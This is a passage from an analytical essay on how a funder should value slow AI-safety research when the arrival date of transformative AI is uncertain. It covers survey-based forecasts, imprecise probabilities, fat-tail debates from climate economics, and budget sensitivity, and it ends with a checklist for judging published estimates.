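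A range of this kind describes one typical person's uncertainty, and the disagreement between people is a separate matter. Adamczewski would show both. The two dates also combine the task and occupation questions, so someone valuing slow research can't pick whichever one suits the argument. (The earlier dates for tasks have had far more coverage.)

Where possible, it is better to ask forecasters directly about the date that matters. In the researcher survey, respondents asked for years gave median 50% and 90% dates of 20 and 50 years for AI doing every task. Those dates put S(40) between 0.10 and 0.50, and a lognormal curve fitted to them gives 0.17. Other respondents were asked for the probability at year 40. Their median answer was 50%, so their S(40) is 0.50, which is the top of that range and about three times the lognormal value.

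The direct answer may be no more accurate, and people disagreed widely, with the middle 70% of answers running from 10% to 95%. But a funder who uses it is relying on something a person believed, and doesn't have to defend a choice of curve.

Forecasters who can't give a precise value for S(20) may still be able to say whether it is above the break-even of 0.20. If most of them say it clearly is, the funder has an answer without needing a full distribution. Asking some forecasters for the chance of arrival by 2046 and others for the chance of arrival after 2046 would help show whether the wording affects answers here too.

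Answers to direct questions also shift with prevailing opinion. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. A funder using that figure would have valued a program due in 2060 at half of V, which most people would now call too high.

AI systems may soon make such questions cheap to ask. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, at a fraction of the cost and time of a team of superforecasters. It is unknown how quickly that skill declines on other kinds of question. Questions about dates twenty years away are very different from traditional ones, so a hundred AI forecasts of S(20) might all share the same errors, and their average would then be very precise but no more reliable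 than a single forecast.

### Deciding with a set of probabilities

Some decision theorists would use imprecise probabilities instead of a single number. The funder would keep every survival function that seems reasonable and compare the options under each. If the slow program is better under all of them, or worse under all of them, the funder can decide without choosing among them.

The five-unit program does neither, so the funder needs a further rule. A funder who wants the best worst case picks the fast project, because the slow program might be worth only 0.5. To limit regret, the funder would instead pick the slow program, which can turn out at most 0.5 units worse than the fast project, while the fast project can turn out 1.5 units worse than the slow program. If the funder can divide the money and returns don't diminish, putting 75% into the slow program limits the largest possible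 regret to 0.375 units.

Both rules are defensible, but they give different answers. The funder no longer has to pick a curve arbitrarily but still has to pick a rule, and that choice is debatable, though it is at least easier for other people to see and criticise. The approach works best as a test of whether more thought about the tail could change the decision. It works badly when the set includes every possible curve, because then almost no slow program can pass or fail.

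### Should anyone cut off the tail?

A funder might instead limit how much the tail counts, for example by ignoring any arrival after year 60. Climate economists have argued about whether such limits are safe.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, roughly estimated that if greenhouse gas concentrations doubled, there would be a 5% chance of the planet eventually warming by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", but his argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Nobody knows the true spread of possible outcomes, and too few extreme cases have been observed to reveal it. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a fat tail, in which probability falls more slowly than exponentially. If the harm grows fast enough to outweigh the falling probability, the expected loss has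 no limit. Weitzman argued that an analyst therefore can't generally pick a cutoff and show that nothing important lies beyond it, as they could with a thin tail.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, proposed a test in which planners consider progressively rarer events. For example, planners writing building codes might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then lower the cutoff to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best policy converges, the tail may matter a great deal but the analysis still works ("weak tail dominance"). If the policy never converges, the analysis fails ("strong tail dominance").

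Nordhaus found that strong dominance requires both a fat tail and unlimited harm. If harm were unlimited, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small its chance of hitting the Earth. He thought this unrealistic and used ice-core data to argue that warming has an upper limit of around 12°C.

The value of slow research easily passes his test. The table assumes a 20-year program and uses the lognormal forecast with 50% probability by year 8 and 90% by year 30.

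| Arrivals counted | Value of the program |
|---|---|
| Up to year 40 | 12.8% of V |
| Up to year 60 | 16.2% |
| Up to year 100 | 18.0% |
| Up to year 200 | 18.6% |
| All | 18.7% |

The lognormal is fat-tailed by Weitzman's definition, but the expected value of slow research is still finite because a program that finishes in time has a fixed value, V. Weitzman's infinite expected loss from climate change therefore has no equivalent here. His point about evidence still applies, because nobody can learn the probability of very late AI arrival from experience.

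The estimated value of a research program can be infinite if its payoff grows without limit. Suppose the payoff grows by 12% for each year AI does not arrive, and the yearly chance of arrival stays at 3%. Each year then adds 1.086 times as much to the total as the year before (1.12 × 0.97), so the sum is infinite. Under a lognormal forecast, the sum is infinite at any positive growth rate. An estimate that relies on compounding therefore needs a limit on the payoff far more than a limit on the dates.

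Capping the tail itself is harder to justify. Nordhaus could cite physical evidence for a maximum amount of warming, but there's no comparable evidence for a latest date of transformative AI. A rule such as "never count more than 5% for late arrival" would also exclude the five-unit program whatever the forecasts are, because that program needs a 20% chance of late arrival. A cap is reasonable when one eccentric forecast accounts for most of the estimated value, provided the analyst also shows the result without the cap.

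### Why a whole budget is less sensitive than one program

For someone who controls many projects, accurate timelines may matter less than all this suggests. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money earmarked for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. In the model, the schedule with the best chance of AGI going well usually involved spending between 5 and 35% of the capital a year.

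Timelines change that schedule. If success was assumed to be hard, the best rate over the first decade was about 35% a year for a median of 2030, 8% for 2040 and 5% for 2050. Those medians date from 2022, and the inputs were the modellers' guesses, so the numbers are more useful for comparing cases than as advice for 2026.

The effect on the funder's success is smaller. Cook used the model to calculate what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken choice between two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the early forecast, and then learned that the later one was right, could raise the chance of success from 12.7% to 17.2%, a gain of about 35%. Correcting the opposite mistake raised it from 17.8% to 21.3%, a gain of about 20%. But shifting credence between the forecasts by less than 10 percentage points, or from 40% to 60%, gained almost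 nothing.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a funder divides a budget between the 20-year program and the fast project, and both have diminishing returns. With a share x going to the slow program, the total value is

5 × S(20) × √x + √(1 − x).

If the funder believes that S(20) is 0.20, the best split is half and half. If S(20) is really 0.24, the slow program is worth 20% more than the funder thought, and the best split gives it 59% of the money. But the half-and-half budget is worth only 0.4% less than the best one, because moving money between the programs near the optimum gains about as much as it loses.

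If the funder's estimate of S(20) is off by a factor of three in either direction, the divided budget loses about 11% of the value it could have had. Someone who must put everything into one project can lose two thirds. This happens if S(20) is really 0.60 and they chose the fast project (1 unit instead of 3), or if S(20) is really 0.067 and they chose the slow program.

A researcher choosing a career, or a small funder with one large grant to make, is closer to the second position than the first. A large funder can also redirect its budget every year, while a researcher who abandons a 20-year program in year 7 may leave little of use behind. Large funders can therefore worry less about the exact tail, as long as they don't cut slow research to nothing because of a confident forecast.

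Cook and Corlouer also found that when the funder expects AGI soon, holding money back for worlds with long timelines is seldom the best plan. Saving was best only if the chance of success was low but rose steeply after a few decades of preparation, the discount rate was low, and influence either stayed affordable or mattered little. This counts against saving for late worlds more than against slow research, which has to be funded now. The model's best plan was to spend faster when research is highly serial, so that progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. However, the model handles research by people outside the funder's control poorly, which Cook and Corlouer say matters most for long timelines.

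### A checklist for published estimates

- Find the finish date of the program and the probability of late arrival used for that date. If the estimate gives only a median timeline, it hasn't valued a slow program.
- Check the last date for which the forecaster stated a probability. Anything beyond it comes from the analyst's curve.
- Work out the highest and lowest S that the stated dates allow, with no curve.
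- Divide the value of the best faster alternative by the slow program's value if it finishes in time. If this break-even lies outside the range, the shape of the tail can't change the decision.
- If it lies inside, look for the result under another curve, and with a fifth of the weight on a forecaster who disagrees.
- See whether "never" counts as late arrival, and whether the payoff keeps growing with the arrival date.
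- Ask what any cited track record covers. Good forecasts of next year's benchmarks are weak evidence about the 2040s.
- Consider whether the decision is about one program or a share of a large budget. A threefold error in the tail can ruin the first and barely dent the second.
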